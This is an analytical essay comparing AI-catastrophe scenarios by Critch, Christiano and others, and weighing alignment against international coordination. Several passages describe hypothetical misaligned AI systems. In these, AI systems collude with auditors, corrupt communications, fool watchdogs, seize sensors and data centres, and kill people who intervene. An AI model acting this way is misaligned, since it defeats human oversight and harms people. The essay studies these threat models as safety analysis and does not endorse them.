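When a disaster requires two failures, asking which is easier to prevent makes more sense than asking which caused it. Suppose alignment fails with probability 30%, and that if it does, people fail to hold the systems back with probability 50%. The risk is 15%, and halving either number lowers it to 7.5%. An agreement to slow down might lower both numbers, because it would give researchers more time to solve alignment. Kosoy and Shulman expected aligned systems to help with coordination, by designing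 cooperative successors or giving governments honest warnings.

Much of the argument under the post was about this choice. Critch wanted new researchers to work on bargaining and shared governance, because large companies already have a strong reason to make their systems do what the companies want. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to do this. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story such companies are trying and failing. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical research, but he thought a researcher's own interests should usually matter more than the difference between the two, and Critch agreed emphatically.

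### Removing one assumption at a time

Shah judged the stories as a whole. The four conditions for an agreement allow a more detailed test, which is to remove one difficulty at a time, keep the rest of the story unchanged, and check whether the catastrophe still follows. In this test, bargaining is successful if the parties make every deal that they all believe would leave them better off. Limits are enforceable if somebody can stop a violator, or switch the systems off, at any time.

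The table adds solved intent alignment to the four conditions and gives a verdict for each story. The words in brackets describe how each author supports the assumption that this condition is missing.

| If the world had | Proxy story | Influence-seeking systems | Production Web | Flash War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely recognition | Perhaps avoided (argued) | Probably avoided (argued) | Disputed (asserted) | May still happen (not raised) |
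| Cheap restraint | Still happens (asserted) | Perhaps avoided (asserted) | Probably avoided (asserted) | Avoided (asserted) |
| Successful bargaining | Still happens (not raised) | Still happens (not raised) | Probably avoided (asserted) | Avoided (asserted) |
| Enforceable limits | Perhaps avoided (argued in part) | Avoided (argued) | Avoided (asserted) | Still happens (not raised) |
| Solved intent alignment | Avoided (asserted, as the premise) | Avoided (argued in part) | Probably avoided (asserted) | Still happens (not raised) |

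A condition can be important even when the result is "still happens", because an agreement needs all of the first four conditions and supplying one achieves nothing if another is missing. A society with all four would avoid every one of these catastrophes. Coordination as a whole therefore passes Shah's test in all four stories, and alignment passes it in three.

In the proxy story, people mostly don't know what has gone wrong. Making restraint easier wouldn't help them, because reformers push in the wrong directions, and neither would better bargaining, because nobody proposes a deal to fix a problem they can't identify. If they could always switch the systems off, they might still recover late, provided they eventually noticed the problem. Shah's comments on Clarke's post support giving this ability more weight than bargaining. He expected people to get stuck mainly because society would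 depend on AI and the systems themselves would resist change, and he gave less weight to competitive pressure, captured regulators and honest disagreement.

The influence-seeking systems revolt because their goals never matched their owners' goals, so solving alignment prevents the revolt by definition. One commenter doubted that they would revolt even if alignment were not solved. The commenter argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another, and compared a joint revolt to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which is possible but unlikely. Someone replied that a joint revolt needs no special coordination, since many of China's military commanders became warlords during the same period, after the central government weakened.

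Alignment might also succeed in some places and fail in others. Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's stayed under human control, with both kinds of state coexisting. People in Japan would then have to bargain with machines that didn't share their values, even though their own AI systems were aligned.

The Production Web is the hardest to judge. If the boards could strike the bargain they wanted, they would restore their meetings, and Critch himself calls such a bargain the winning outcome. But they would have to discover the problem in those meetings, which may be difficult if the objectives are as opaque as he says. Recognising the problem might not be enough, because the boards in his comments already understand what they are giving up. Shulman, however, expected governments that understood the danger to step in. The story is clearest about enforcement,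 since people realise what is happening before the resources run out and fail only because they can no longer shut the companies down.

Solving intent alignment would not prevent the Flash War, because intent alignment concerns motive and the detection system in that story makes a mistake. In the version with people in the loop, the people also do exactly what their country told them to do. Shulman objects that a powerful AI would forecast the danger, but that requires the AI to be competent as well as aligned. Recognizing the danger might not prevent the war either, because a government that fears a deliberate attack more than a malfunction can still choose to automate. An agreement not to automate would prevent it. The Flash War takes up only a few sentences of Critch's post, but it supports his view of coordination better than the four versions of the Production Web do.

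The outcome depends on bargaining only in Critch's two stories, and in both he asserts that bargaining fails. Christiano gives arguments for more of his assumptions, but those arguments are mostly about recognition and enforcement.

This test doesn't work on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, because they don't predict a catastrophe. If one of their conditions for an agreement turned out to be easy to meet, none of their predictions would fail. Testing their view would require comparing many cases to see whether changing a single actor's behaviour often makes little difference to the risk, as they believe.

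### Christiano's more competent society

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier. In it, he comes close to running the removal test himself. He describes a world where alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales.

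AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city after corrupting the communications that would have revealed it. People fix each problem by penalising systems for frauds that come to light later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules let people trace an attack to somebody who must pay for the damage. States sign treaties against the worst abuses.

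All these repairs train the systems to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. At first this is nearly the same as preventing problems, but people gradually lose the ability to tell the two apart. They train AI watchdogs to look for trouble, but the watchdogs can always produce something frightening, so people stop listening. Eventually the systems seize the sensors and data centres, stop or kill anybody who might intervene, and replace the training data with endless good news, so things look perfect by every measure people had set up.

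One reader thought that an inspection system could earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that people would train systems to explain risks to them, so the plan would have to not look clearly bad even after somebody had pointed out every catch. It might depend on the behaviour of tiny machines, or on interactions between computer systems that no human could follow. He acknowledged that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

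In this story, unlike the earlier ones, many people become frightened while they still understand enough to shut everything down, and regulation works for years. Another commenter on Critch's post took the story as evidence against the hope that constant vigilance could keep imperfectly aligned systems safe, since people in the story try this and it works only for a while.

But Christiano doesn't explain why the United States and China don't agree to shut the machines down together, which is the agreement that would matter most. Nobody can shut them down alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and Americans can see from AI forecasts what would happen if they stopped and China didn't. The rules that his society does adopt don't significantly reduce American competitiveness, because people can tell in advance which proposals would. His states are good at agreements that require almost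 no sacrifice, but they never try one that requires a large one.

A reader asked why people couldn't use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt, and AI systems to enforce it, when many of them were already frightened. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible. He said it might be the easiest way to avoid this failure, although it wasn't the intervention he focused on. The story therefore gives good reason to doubt that a society can stay safe by repairing one fault after another, but no reason to think that a society able to agree on a halt would fail.

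Christiano also ruled out Critch's reading of such stories. He wrote in the comments that every machine in his own story is misaligned, and that none is trying to help people but failing because of how it interacts with other machines. He later added that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web too, though he thought AI progress posed other risks that intent alignment wouldn't prevent.

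He is "a bit skeptical" that real society would be as competent and unified as the one in the story, and he describes an alternative in which AI commits fraud everywhere, people yell at one another and the means of correcting anything break down early. Yet he expects a better outcome than the story's, mainly because he thinks people will have longer to work on the problem and make much more progress. The story covers about three years between a slightly strange world and the end, and he guessed that the real interval would be between three and thirty. So his optimism rests more on time and technical progress than on faith in governments. But the time available depends partly on coordination, because, as he notes, competition between the United States and China could lead to very fast adoption.

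### Does gradual disempowerment fill the gap?

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gives a fuller account of how people could lose control without a sudden takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on soldiers for protection has to keep them reasonably satisfied, whatever its leaders want. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence shrinks and people become easier to ignore. Losses of influence also reinforce one another, since those with economic power can influence culture and politics, and political decisions affect who has economic power.

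This could weaken ordinary people even if they remain as united as before and fully understand the danger. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A strike by half of them would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and workers supplied only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%, so the workers would have much less leverage.

This argument partly answers Christiano's question about where the proceeds go. An AI system can serve its owner faithfully while the owner, whether a company or a ministry, has less and less reason to care about anyone else. Most people own little of the economy, so they could lose out well before shareholders did. The argument also supports a deadline better than Critch's remark that governments eventually fall behind, because it explains why people who wait to demand a limit will be in a weaker position to get one.

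"Gradual Disempowerment" explains much less about why governments and companies would fail to agree while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to replace people to lose out to those who don't. This applies to actors who hold back alone, like Critch's companies and Christiano's states that slow down. A group of large powers that held back together would face less of this pressure, and the paper's main mechanism doesn't show that such a group can't form. Leaders might not want to form it if they expected to keep their own power as everyone else lost theirs. They would then be content with the outcome, rather than failing to reach an agreement they all preferred, and the people who objected would have no part in the negotiations.

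The same gap appears in a later online exchange about whether coalitions that protect human values would lose out to coalitions that don't. One commenter replied that if people solved alignment well, coordination should be at least as easy as anything else they might use superintelligence for. They cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between them. They also asked why a losing coalition would let its values disappear slowly when it could threaten nuclear war.

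Consensus-1 would solve the enforcement problem only if both governments could confirm that it served the treaty rather than either of them. Confirming this is itself an alignment problem, made harder because each side would have to trust a system its rival had helped to build. The governments would also have to agree to build it before either side gained a decisive lead.
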